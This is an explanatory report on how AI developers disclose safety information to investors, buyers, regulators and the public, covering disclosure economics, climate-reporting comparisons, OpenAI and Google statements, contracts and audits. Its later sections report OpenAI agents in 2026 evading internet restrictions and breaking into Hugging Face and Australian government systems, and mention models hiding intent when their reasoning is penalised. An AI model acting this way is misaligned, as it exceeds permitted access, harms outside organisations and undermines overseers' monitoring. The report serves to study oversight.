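In the coalition's first phase, 19 of 44 companies published AI principles for the first time. Some told the investors that the coalition had prompted or sped up the decision. Many other companies published principles in the same period, after ChatGPT drew attention to the subject, so some of the 19 would probably have done so anyway. World Benchmarking Alliance also found that companies still gave few details of how they apply their principles.

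### Filings with securities regulators

Listed companies have to tell shareholders some things whether or not anyone asks. In the US, they file an annual report on Form 10-K and announce significant events on Form 8-K, generally within four business days. Many of these duties apply only to material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small language model to classify the tone of those with enough readable text. Of these, it labelled 4,952 (about two thirds) positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral.

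That proportion is less damning than it may sound, because companies use the form to announce partnerships and financial results, and a cheerful filing can still be accurate. It matters more that companies rarely mentioned safety. Many also put AI news under a voluntary catch-all heading, which suggests that they were unsure where it belonged or whether they had to report it.

Strauss and colleagues propose a separate heading for AI incidents, modelled on a 2023 rule for cyberattacks, and a permanent section on AI in the annual report. Companies would report events with a meaningful effect on the business, such as a model that misprices loans. An alarming test result that cost the company nothing might still go unreported, because this threshold, known as materiality, is meant to protect investors rather than the public.

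Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell reviewed a wider range of documents for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaigners. Their review, *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, examined over 200 formal reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others. The table shows the share of the 50 companies that covered a topic in each type of document.

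| Topic | Financial reports | AI reports and policies |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory risks to the company | 82% | 0% |
| Cybersecurity breaches, data loss and IT failures | 78% | 10% |
| Fairness and bias | 36% | 44% |
| Commitment to responsible AI | 30% | 52% |
| Effects on national or global security | 4% | 2% |

Companies mostly used financial reports to describe risks to their business, and were more likely to state their principles in documents about AI. Investors who read only the annual report may therefore miss a company's commitments, and members of the public may miss the legal risks it lists if they read only its AI policy.

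Allison-Hope and colleagues counted any mention of a topic, even a borderline one, so these percentages overstate how much useful detail companies gave. The reports generally lacked figures and did not cover the risks of specific AI models. Only three of the 25 technology companies mentioned effects on national or global security in the documents.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's listing documents

As private companies, OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to avoid regular filings. Before the JOBS Act of 2012, a US company had to register with the regulator once it had 500 shareholders. The threshold is now 2,000 shareholders, or 500 who fall below certain levels of income or wealth. Employees who receive shares as pay do not count, and a special purpose vehicle counts as one shareholder however many people invest through it. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse these changes so that a company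 cannot raise billions from hundreds of investors without reporting to the public.

A stock market listing would end the exemption, because a company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus describing its main risks. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* mentions the initial public offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic but cites no listing documents. Neither company's prospectus appears to be public yet, so what they will tell shareholders about safety is unknown. US rules allow a company to submit a draft to the regulator confidentially before publishing its prospectus.

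A prospectus could describe what might go wrong more frankly than a system card does, since listing a risk helps protect the company if shareholders later sue. It may be less informative about what the company does to prevent those problems. Partnership on AI has published draft recommendations to help companies report on AI, including how the board oversees it, under existing standards. The recommendations cover the company as a whole, and Partnership on AI treats system cards as a separate tool for other audiences.

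### Whether any frontier developer has answered a funder

There seems to be no public example of a frontier developer completing a funder's standard safety questionnaire. None of the ten companies in the AI Company Data Initiative's case studies is a frontier developer, and the World Benchmarking Alliance describes the largest cloud companies as hard to reach in its account of its talks with shareholders.

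Frontier developers may have answered such questions in private. Due diligence is normally confidential, and a large investor would have no reason to publish what it learned. Smaller investors therefore cannot use any such answers, and nobody outside the deal can compare them with what the developer tells the public. A pension fund that wants to know how OpenAI or Anthropic answers a fixed list of safety questions can read the Future of Life Institute's survey, which is free and covers dangers that the investors' own forms leave out.

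## Whether the audience changes the answer

A researcher could test whether the audience changes the answer by asking one developer the same question about the same model at the same time, varying only who would read the reply. Nobody seems to have published such a test on AI developers. Buyers receive many of their answers under confidentiality agreements, and outsiders know almost nothing about what developers tell funders.

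Who reads the answers could affect whether the developer answers, how much it says, and whether its answer is accurate. One of these can improve without the others. Suppose six attacks got past a model's safeguards in testing. Asked how many succeeded, the developer might leave the question blank on a public form and tell a buyer, in confidence, about only four. The buyer would know far more than the public but still have a wrong answer.

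Economists have worked out in some detail when a company will answer at all, and researchers have studied how companies report emissions to different readers. For AI, there are only a few documents to compare.

### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both argue that sellers will reveal what they know about their products because buyers take silence as a bad sign. The argument assumes that a seller can keep quiet but cannot lie, and that telling the truth costs nothing.

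Suppose the quality of companies' safeguards ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and each company wants readers to think as highly of it as possible. If every company kept quiet, readers would assume the average, 0.5, so any company above 0.5 would gain by answering. Readers would then infer that the silent companies lie between 0 and 0.5, and would assume 0.25 for each. Companies above 0.25 would now answer too, and the process would repeat until only the very worst had nothing to gain by answering.

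In practice, plenty of companies leave questions blank. Verrecchia explained this in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) by adding a cost, such as the help that an answer gives to competitors. Call the cost c, and let t be the quality of a company that doesn't mind either way. If it answers, readers see its true quality and it pays the cost, which leaves t − c. If it stays silent, readers give it the average quality of all the silent companies, t/2. It is indifferent when:

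t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

Only companies above 2c answer, where c is the cost of answering. At a cost of 0.2, the threshold is 0.4 and 60% of companies answer. At a cost of 0.4, only 20% do.

Answering a public form can easily hurt a company more than answering a restricted one, because competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers can read the answers too. If c is 0.2 on a buyer's form and 0.4 on a public one, companies between 0.4 and 0.8 will answer the buyer's form but not the public one. The silent companies then average 0.2 on the buyer's form and 0.4 on the public one, so a reader should think less badly of a company that skips a public questionnaire than of one that skips a buyer's.

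The value of a good answer also depends on who reads it. If the reader's good opinion is worth half as much to the company, the threshold doubles, just as it would if answering took twice the effort. A large developer gains little by impressing a small city, so it might ignore the city's form even if answering took only a few hours.

Bogen and colleagues suggest, based on the OECD reports, that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could and refer readers to documents they have already prepared. This would be consistent with public answers carrying more risk. But these companies also have the most published documents to link to, so they may have given some short answers to save time.

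Readers who overestimate silent companies make silence more attractive. Suppose half of readers assume that a silent company is average, at 0.5, and the other half judge correctly. Silence is then worth t/4 + 0.25, and with a cost of 0.2, the threshold for answering rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Cost of answering | Share that answers if all readers judge silence correctly | Share that answers if half of readers take silence as average |
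|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 13% |

Even when answering is free, a third of companies keep quiet in the last column because the trusting readers overrate them.

People can be too trusting when information is withheld. In experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) gave one player a secret number from 1 to 5, which that player could show to a second player or keep hidden, but could not lie about. The second player earned more for guessing close to the number, and the first earned more when the guess was high. First players tended to show high numbers and hide low ones. Many second players were not suspicious enough when they saw nothing and guessed too high, and the players who hid their numbers were, on average, right about how the others would guess.

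Repeated feedback made the guessers more sceptical. A company that buys software every month might learn in the same way, but only if it later found out what the blanks had concealed, which it probably never will when the risks are rare and serious. The experiments support the idea that some readers are too trusting, but they don't show that half of an AI developer's readers are.

A silent company may also have nothing to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers readers who cannot tell whether a silent company has any information. If readers in the example think there is a 50% chance that a company never ran the test, companies with results below about 0.41 lose nothing by staying silent, because they look the same as companies without a result. A requester can make it harder to hide a low result by asking whether the company ran the test before asking what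 it found.

### One statement for two audiences

With AI, it isn't safe to assume, as these models do, that every reader wants the same thing or that companies tell the truth when they speak. An investor may be pleased to hear that an AI system can do a week's programming unsupervised, while a regulator may be alarmed. A developer could therefore be tempted to describe the system as powerful to the investor and limited to the regulator.

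Farrell and Gibbons analysed this problem in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). In their model, the speaker can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it, so each listener has to consider whether the speaker has a reason to lie. They found that a statement can be believable in public even when it would not be in private.

In an invented example, a developer's model is either very capable or modest. Investors' belief that the model is very capable is worth 8 to the developer if it is true, but only 3 if the model is modest, because the investors will eventually be disappointed. If the regulator believes the model is very capable, it imposes conditions that cost the developer 5 in either case.

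In private, both developers tell investors that their model is very capable and tell the regulator that it is modest, so neither audience learns anything. If each has to make one public statement, the developer with the capable model gains 8 − 5 = 3 by saying that it is capable. The other would get 3 − 5 = −2 from the same claim, so it does better to admit that its model is modest. Investors and the regulator then both learn which developer has the capable model.

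Publicity can also prevent honesty that would occur in private. If the regulator's conditions cost 10 rather than 5, both developers call their models modest in public and the statement is worthless. Similarly, a developer might tell a government testing body about a weakness to get help worth 2 in fixing it, but would keep quiet if the admission had to be public and would cost 6 in lost sales. Farrell and Gibbons call the helpful effect of a second audience "discipline" and the harmful one "subversion".

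Which of these applies to a safety questionnaire depends on the question. Answering publicly seems most useful when the developer wants different readers to believe opposite things, as with capabilities, and most harmful when it has an honest reason to confide in one reader. Nobody has measured what the developer and its readers gain or lose in each case. Answers to buyers are also not entirely free of consequences, since a false statement in a sales contract can lead to a lawsuit.

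### What climate questionnaires suggest

CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, sends companies questionnaires about climate change on behalf of investors and large buyers. Companies have been able to choose between publishing their responses and showing them only to the investors and buyers who asked. Researchers can therefore study, across many companies, choices similar to those that AI developers make mostly in private.

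*Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Depoers, Jeanjean and Jérôme, 2016) came closest to testing whether the same company gives two audiences different answers. It found that large French listed companies reported lower emissions, on average, in their own reports than to CDP. CDP's questionnaire is mainly for investors, while a corporate report also goes to customers, employees and campaigners, so companies may have wanted to look cleaner to the wider audience.

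But a lower figure can still be accurate. Suppose a company emits 100,000 tonnes at its own sites and causes another 40,000 by buying electricity. If it reports both amounts to CDP but only the first in its annual report, the annual report's total is 29% lower, though both totals are correct for what they cover. The annual report is less complete, and a reader who saw only that report could easily be misled. Many companies also publish their CDP responses, so the study compares two forms of reporting more than it compares private reporting with public reporting.

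In *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change* (2013), Jira and Toffel studied how thousands of suppliers in 49 countries responded to CDP requests from multinational buyers. Suppliers were more likely to answer when more buyers asked and when the buyers seemed committed to using the information. Suppliers in more profitable industries, or in countries that regulated greenhouse gases, were also more likely to answer. The same factors were associated with fuller answers and a greater willingness to make them public.

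This is encouraging for buyers who work together, such as the GovAI Coalition's members, and suggests that a buyer should explain how it will use the answers. But the results are associations. Buyers may have been most eager to question suppliers they already expected to cooperate, which would produce some of the same pattern.

In *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks* (2021), Flammer, Toffel and Viswanathan used CDP data on large US companies in the S&P 500 to study shareholder pressure. Companies disclosed more about their climate risks after shareholders filed environmental proposals. The increase was larger when the shareholders were institutions, and largest when those institutions were long-term investors. Companies that disclosed their risks after such pressure also rose in value.

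The rise in value suggests that disclosure doesn't necessarily deter investors, though it doesn't show that the companies told shareholders anything they hid from others. The sizes of these effects would mean little for AI because the circumstances are so different.

The most important difference is that emissions are measured in units. A reader who finds two different totals for one company knows the difference needs explaining, and can ask which sites and sources each total includes. Statements such as "We conduct rigorous red teaming" and "we work with external experts" have no unit, so they cannot conflict in this way. Almost every reader also prefers lower emissions, whereas a more capable model pleases some readers and worries others.

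Buyers also have more reason to ask about emissions than about AI safety. A company that reports the emissions of its whole supply chain needs its suppliers' figures, but a chatbot's buyer doesn't normally have to report the harm the underlying model does to strangers. The CDP studies also cover large numbers of companies, many of which depend on their customers or shareholders, while the few frontier developers can often refuse a request.

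A detailed emissions figure is safe to publish, but a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help someone else do it. A developer that tells the public less than it tells a government institute may therefore have a better reason than a company that gives a lower emissions figure in its brochure.

### OpenAI on external testing

OpenAI has described outside testing in its spring 2026 answer to the Future of Life Institute survey, in its April 2025 report to the OECD and, in a different sense, in its documents for business customers. The first two are public.

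| | Future of Life Institute survey | OECD report | Customer documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Tests of GPT-5.5 for dangerous capabilities before release | Testing in general, with GPT-4o and o1 as examples | Security of customers' data and OpenAI's systems |
| Outside testers | US and UK government institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and FAR.AI | US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo and over 100 outside red teamers | Unnamed auditors and security testers |
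| Access | Early versions and release candidates, including versions without the usual refusals | Red teamers used versions from different stages over several months | Not discussed for tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Payment and other ties | Lists which testers have no financial or governance ties | Calls METR and Apollo "independent" | Calls the auditors independent |
| Publication | Findings from before release need OpenAI's approval | OpenAI reports findings in system cards "where possible and relevant" | Customers can request or log in to see the main audit report |

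OpenAI's survey answer gives much more detail on access, independence and publication than its OECD answer. The institute asked about each of these separately, whereas the OECD asked how the company tests its models and whether it uses independent outside expertise. OpenAI answered the question about outside expertise with "Yes" and a reference to its previous answer.

One passage appears in both documents almost word for word. In 2025, OpenAI told the OECD that it had worked with METR, Apollo and the two government institutes "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". In 2026, it gave the Future of Life Institute the same sentence with SecureBio and Irregular added, and extended the next sentence to say it would "empower external testers to publish their own findings".

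OpenAI's follow-up answers qualified the impression from its earlier answers that testers could publish what they liked and that Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, which it called "independent", had no financial ties to it. OpenAI gave these follow-up answers in the same survey, to the same public audience, because the institute asked more specific questions.

The year between the documents could explain other differences. By 2026, OpenAI may have had more outside testers and been more used to explaining its arrangements with them. The comparison therefore cannot show that OpenAI was more open with one requester than the other, only that it will publish quite detailed and sometimes awkward information if asked directly.

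OpenAI tells business customers about a different kind of test, the security audit. Its *Trust Portal*, where customers can begin a security review, offers an auditor's SOC 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that independent third parties audit the company's infrastructure, "including red team and adversarial assessments". Neither page's public text names an outside body that tests for dangerous capabilities.

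"Red team" here means people who try to break into OpenAI's systems. In the Future of Life Institute survey, it mostly means people who try to make the model do something harmful. OpenAI's OECD report includes both meanings, since it also describes simulated attacks on the company's networks by the security firm SpecterOps. A buyer who ticks "independent red teaming" after reading the customer page could believe it had checked for both kinds of testing.

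The portal does include some information about model behaviour. In one update, OpenAI summarises its research on models that exploit loopholes and warns that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" mostly teaches it to hide its intent. But OpenAI presents this as research news, so buyers would have to work out whether it applies to the product on sale.

Some documents come with binding conditions. Anyone who opens OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* through Salesforce's page for it accepts OpenAI's terms on behalf of their employer, and people without the authority to do so may not read it. The terms give OpenAI some control over an audit report that reaches buyers through another company, but the confidential material concerns OpenAI's security controls.

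A member of the public who reads the survey therefore learns more about dangerous capabilities than a buyer who reads only the customer pages. The most likely reason is that most buyers don't ask, although one might expect confidentiality to let them learn more than the public. A large customer could still ask OpenAI privately and get an excellent or poor answer without anyone else knowing.

In one clear case, a restricted reader received more than the public did. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given the UK AI Security Institute prototype safeguards and unpublished information, including the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. OpenAI said this made the tests more rigorous and weaknesses easier to find. However, the UK institute is a government body with expert staff, not a buyer or funder.

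### How Google's public account changed

Google shows how much a company's answer can change even when the audience stays the same. In April 2025 its account of outside tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted within weeks, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline from a group that campaigns to pause AI development:

- On 3 April, Google explained that it had not published a model card because the release was experimental.
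- On 9 April, it did not answer Fortune's direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in testing, and a spokesperson mentioned only internal tests.
- On 16 April, it published a model card that did not mention external testing.
- On 28 April, it added a reference to "third party external testers" without identifying them.

Between the last two dates, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said on social media that the late and "meager" model card suggested Google had not finished its safety testing, Fortune reported. Grossman and Milgrom would expect an outsider to draw that conclusion. If outside testers had in fact been at work, Google's silence had made it look worse than it was, so it had a reason to say more.

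The timing fits with criticism having prompted the update, but Google may have planned to revise the card anyway. The phrase it added disclosed very little. Google's report to the OECD is similarly vague about red teaming, referring to "both internal and external teams". When the Future of Life Institute asked a year later which organisations had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. As with OpenAI, a precise question seems to have helped, although the different model and the year's delay could also explain the change.

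### Sending different information to different readers

If some readers can safely and usefully receive more information than others, a developer could openly plan for this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a system. Governments would receive everything, including details of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks and safeguards, such as test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses.

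In cybersecurity, for example, only governments would see where a developer's data centres are and which weaknesses it knows about in its own software. Governments, experts and other developers would all learn that a model had discovered a new kind of vulnerability. A developer could also tell only some parts of a government about a dangerous capability.

The proposal includes answers to several reasons for silence:

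- Developers would receive other companies' information only if they contributed their own.
- Reports to competitors and outside experts could leave out the developer's name, while governments would know it.
- Developers could pay a deposit when they joined and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith.
- If reporting became a legal duty, the law could protect companies from liability that arose from their reports.

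In Verrecchia's terms, all four make silence less attractive relative to disclosure. Anonymity may not achieve much in an industry with so few leading companies, and Kolt and colleagues accept that readers could sometimes guess the developer from the tests it ran. They also admit that their categories overlap. For example, a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard, which competitors would see, and a capability, which they would not.

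Under the proposal, buyers, funders and the general public would not receive the information. That is understandable for information about weapons, but it leaves a hospital or pension fund with only what the developer chooses to publish. Two of the ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and Kolt did his part of the work there, so the proposal may reflect what a developer would find acceptable. It would still require developers to disclose much more to governments than was usual at the time.

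Parts of the idea have since become practice. The EU's documentation form divides information between regulators and downstream developers, and the UK AI Security Institute's access to OpenAI's unpublished material is close to the original proposal. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

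US policy has been less steady. When Kolt and colleagues wrote, an executive order by President Biden required developers of the largest models to give the federal government their red-team results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and US government testers now depend largely on developers' cooperation. None of these arrangements gives an ordinary buyer or investor a right to the results.

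### Restricted or public answers

The main argument for restricting who can read the answers is that developers can then give more detail. A developer can tell a competent reader how an attack worked, which safeguard failed and whether the repair holds. It would be wrong to publish those details while other models might have the same flaw. Confidentiality also makes answering easier for a small vendor that worries about competitors or public-records requests.

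Mandatory disclosure could even reduce what developers learn about their own systems. A developer that has not tested for a dangerous capability can truthfully say that it has found none, and Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may avoid rigorous tests if the law requires them to disclose the results.

But extra detail helps only if the reader can judge it, and restricted answers have few readers. Suppose each ordinary reader independently has a 2% chance of noticing that an answer is false. Five buyers who receive it in confidence have about a 10% chance between them, while 100 public readers have about 87%. One specialist with a 50% chance would do as well as 34 ordinary readers. An answer restricted to a government testing institute may therefore get better scrutiny than a public one that few people read closely, but one restricted to five small companies probably won't.

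Someone who spots the error also has to be free to point it out. A buyer bound by a confidentiality agreement can refuse to buy but may not be allowed to warn other buyers. Bankston could challenge Google because he and Google's other readers had the same document. Former employees, rival researchers and outside testers often know things that a buyer does not, but they can contradict only the answers they can see.

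Private answers also let a developer give two readers different accounts without either finding out, as in Farrell and Gibbons's example. A legal duty to be truthful reduces the temptation to do this. A buyer may be able to sue over a false statement in a contract, whereas a newspaper reader usually cannot. This could make some restricted answers more accurate than public ones, but only if the buyer could discover a false answer and the answers are specific enough to be false.

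Bogen and colleagues suggest layered reports for the OECD, with accessible summaries for general readers and technical annexes for experts. Their proposal is for public reports, but a requester could restrict part of an annex. The restricted part should contain only information that could do harm if it became public, because a company free to choose what to restrict will be tempted to hide anything embarrassing.

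For external testing, a developer can still publish who tested which model, whether it paid the testers, how long they had, who controlled publication and whether serious problems remained at release. None of this would help an attacker much, and OpenAI has already published some of it. The developer can instead give the method of a successful attack and the details of an unfixed weakness to readers with the skill to use them.

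The public part should also list the subjects that the restricted part covers, and the confidentiality agreement should let people who read the restricted part say publicly if the two conflict. The developer could still withhold the details, but it would have a reason to keep the two parts consistent. A buyer too small to negotiate such terms would do better to ask for a public answer, since it can then rely on other people to scrutinize it.

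## Checking answers and acting on them

A reader of a completed questionnaire has to decide how far to trust each answer and which answers to act on. The first decision needs little technical knowledge, because many answers come with no evidence.

### Grading the evidence

A reader can mark each answer as one of three things:

- a claim, if the company only asserts it;
- a documented claim, if the company supplies a document that supports that particular answer;
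- a checked claim, if someone outside the company has examined the evidence and reported the result in their own words.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, for instance, Z.ai ticked five emergency measures, and each tick is an unverified claim. Anthropic gave links on the same subject, and its answer is also unverified until the reader finds a passage that answers the question.

OpenAI's survey answer on monitoring its internal coding agents is a documented claim because it links to a post explaining how the monitoring works. The post includes limits that the answer omits. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI described monitoring as one control among several and said its monitor's perfect score on a sabotage test came from an exercise that was easier in some ways than real use. But OpenAI wrote both the answer and the post, so the post adds detail but isn't independent evidence.

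When an outsider has checked a developer's claim, readers need to find out exactly what the outsider checked. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. They state that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions, apart from those they note. Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, says the agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack. Nearly all the data came from one week. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but the investigation did not cover OpenAI's claims about its monitoring or its handling of other incidents.

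These grades rate the evidence, not how safe the company is. An unflattering claim needs less support than a flattering one. For example, OpenAI answered that it had no written policy on notifying authorities about risk thresholds, and it had no obvious reason to make that up.

### From a grade to a decision

Once the answers have grades, the reader can work through the important ones:

1. Ask for the missing document by name. "Please send the date and written findings of your last emergency drill" is harder to deflect than "please provide evidence".
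2. Compare the answer with the system card and with incident reports, checking that all of them concern the same model and period.
3. Test whatever the product allows.
4. Put the answers that would change the decision into the contract or investment terms.

Incident reports are useful for the second step, but a company that publishes none may still have had incidents. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* says that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had reported them. OpenAI said it had not disclosed its agents' use of a dormant German wiki because this was not a security incident.

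In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary framework for reporting unexpected behaviour by AI models. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, which may include those where OpenAI has to notify someone outside the company, have no fixed timetable.

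Testing can expose a bad product but rarely proves that a serious failure is very unlikely. If a product fails at a rate p, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. A buyer whose 100 tests all succeed can rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000 at the same confidence, the buyer would need about 3,000 successes in a row. The result applies only to the kinds of request the buyer tested, and an attacker will look for others.

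A buyer also cannot test what happens inside the developer's own research systems, so it relies on documents, outside checks and any information that emerges later.

### OpenAI's answers and the summer of 2026

OpenAI's survey answers are a useful example because the company soon had to explain publicly how some of its internal controls had failed. In training and tests between May and July 2026, its agents got around restrictions on internet access and entered other organisations' systems. Those affected included Hugging Face and several Australian government websites.

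| Survey answer, spring 2026 | Grade at the time | What OpenAI said later | Do the two conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitoring system covers all "standard" internal coding agent deployments | Documented claim | The monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident | Not necessarily |
| The company has formal incident plans with thresholds for escalation | Claim | The plan existed, but staff should have responded sooner to early signals | No, but the plan worked badly |
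| No written policy requires it to notify authorities when a model exceeds its unacceptable-risk threshold | Unflattering claim | It was too slow to tell Australia about an incident | No; these are different kinds of notification |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had been monitoring many of its training runs and a "significant majority" of internal coding agent use. The survey answer could still have been accurate, because a test of hacking ability is arguably not a "standard" coding agent deployment. The Future of Life Institute had also asked about models in broad internal use, whereas an unreleased research model drove most of the incident.

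But a reader who took the answer to mean that OpenAI monitored its most capable models wherever they ran would have been wrong. The word "standard" should have led readers to ask which internal uses the monitor did not cover. An accurate reply would have revealed the gap before the incident.

OpenAI now claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors for this retrospective review, so they may do less well against new kinds of behaviour.

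An alert is also useful only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that on-call staff decided not to stop the test. An internal team had noticed some of the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. OpenAI's survey answer about thresholds and on-call staff was probably true, but it couldn't show how those staff would respond to a real warning.

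### The delay in telling Australia

The survey's notification question was about test results, but Australia needed to hear about something a model had already done to a government website. A company could have a strict policy for reporting test results and none for reporting incidents, so the delay neither confirms nor contradicts OpenAI's answer.

The institute had also asked a more relevant question, about OpenAI's emergency measures, and OpenAI's answer had not mentioned a 24-hour line to government agencies. OpenAI may still have had one, and a line to US agencies might not have helped Australia, but the omission was a good reason to ask whom OpenAI would call and how quickly.

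The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on emails and messages that the government released to parliament:

- On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.
- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a government address meant for security tips from the public.
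- On 19 September, the prime minister's office learned of the incident.

OpenAI therefore took at least 29 days to report an incident it had already identified, and the government took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office. The agency that received the email can confirm when it arrived, but outsiders rely on OpenAI for the date it discovered the incident.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An incident can stay out of public records because the victim hasn't noticed it.

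OpenAI's accounts also differ on whether the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In its September email, the company said it had found no evidence of this. A government briefing on 18 September gave the same assurance while agency staff were still reviewing their logs. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), summarising the company's later public statement, includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. An early notice is still useful, but the recipient should treat it as a claim and ask for corrections.

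OpenAI has since promised to act faster. Kwon said it would notify affected organisations even when it had only partial information, and The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that it told New South Wales about another case within 48 hours. Nine days after Kwon's testimony, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company contacts an organisation immediately once it is "confident" that it has identified something. He did not commit to a deadline, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. The two promises are compatible, but a company that decides for itself when it is confident can still take weeks to notify those affected.

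None of this shows that OpenAI lied in the survey or that its competitors are more careful. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had found no similar cases involving Australian government websites, but that was also a self-report. This kind of check is possible only when a company has answered the questions.

### What makes a false answer costly

Suppose a false answer would win a vendor a contract worth $200,000 in profit but cost it $500,000 if the buyer found out. A vendor that cares only about money gains from lying if the chance of discovery is below 40%. Better checks and larger penalties both make lying less attractive.

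A buyer can penalize false answers through a warranty, a contractual promise that a statement is true. If the statement is false, the buyer can usually claim compensation without proving that the vendor lied. But many contracts say that the signed document is the whole agreement, so the buyer should attach the questionnaire or copy the important answers into the contract. The buyer should also check whether the contract caps damages, for example at one year's fees.

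A contract clause has to be specific enough for the buyer to show that the vendor has broken it. "The vendor monitors its AI agents" would be hard to enforce. A better clause would list the systems that the monitoring covers, require the vendor to report any gap, and require it to notify a named contact within 48 hours of first suspecting unauthorised access, even if it is still investigating. A vendor that builds on another company's model will need a matching promise from that company, or it may be unable to keep its own.

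An investor with enough bargaining power can get similar promises before investing, release the money in stages, or require the company to report serious incidents to the board. These terms help only if the investor is willing to enforce them.

Public authorities can also act on false claims. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general content. All three companies settled. Their claims were specific enough to disprove, unlike a statement that a company "takes safety seriously".

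Investors can sue as well. Strauss and colleagues count seven US securities class actions over false or misleading statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 up to their October report. They call this a near-exponential rise, but three years of small numbers are weak evidence for that. The counts also don't show how many of the lawsuits concerned safety.

A false safety answer would normally have to be material to support such a lawsuit. US courts weigh both the probability and the magnitude of an event, so even an unlikely catastrophe could be material if it would ruin the company.

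California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law does not limit these rules to official filings, so they could plausibly cover an answer to a public survey or a buyer's form.

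The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company raising billions, the investigation and publicity would probably matter more than the fine. A buyer who received a false answer would need a contract or another law to recover its losses.

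### What an outside audit could add

An auditor can examine records that customers would not normally see. To check OpenAI's claim about monitoring, it could compare a list of everywhere the company's models ran with a list of where the monitors ran. If the monitors missed 10% of runs, a random sample of 30 runs would include at least one unmonitored run 96% of the time. If they missed 1%, a sample of that size would include one only 26% of the time.

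The auditor would also have to check that the company's list was complete, for example by comparing it with records of computing use. A perfect result for "standard deployments" would not reveal dangerous activity in tests that the company had left off the list.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Until then, buyers and investors depend mainly on checks that developers agree to, such as the six-day investigation at OpenAI.

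Even a compulsory audit can be narrow. If the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework, a company with no policy on notifying authorities cannot fail on that point. Readers therefore need to know what standard the auditor used, which systems it examined and whether the company could edit the report. A buyer could ask for this information in the contract, along with notice of any serious failure the auditor finds.

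### Whether a safety answer has decided a deal

There seems to be no public record of a purchase or investment that went ahead or collapsed because of a developer's answer to a safety questionnaire. Some buyers refuse to consider a supplier that has not filled in a form, but that doesn't show that the answers affect their decisions.

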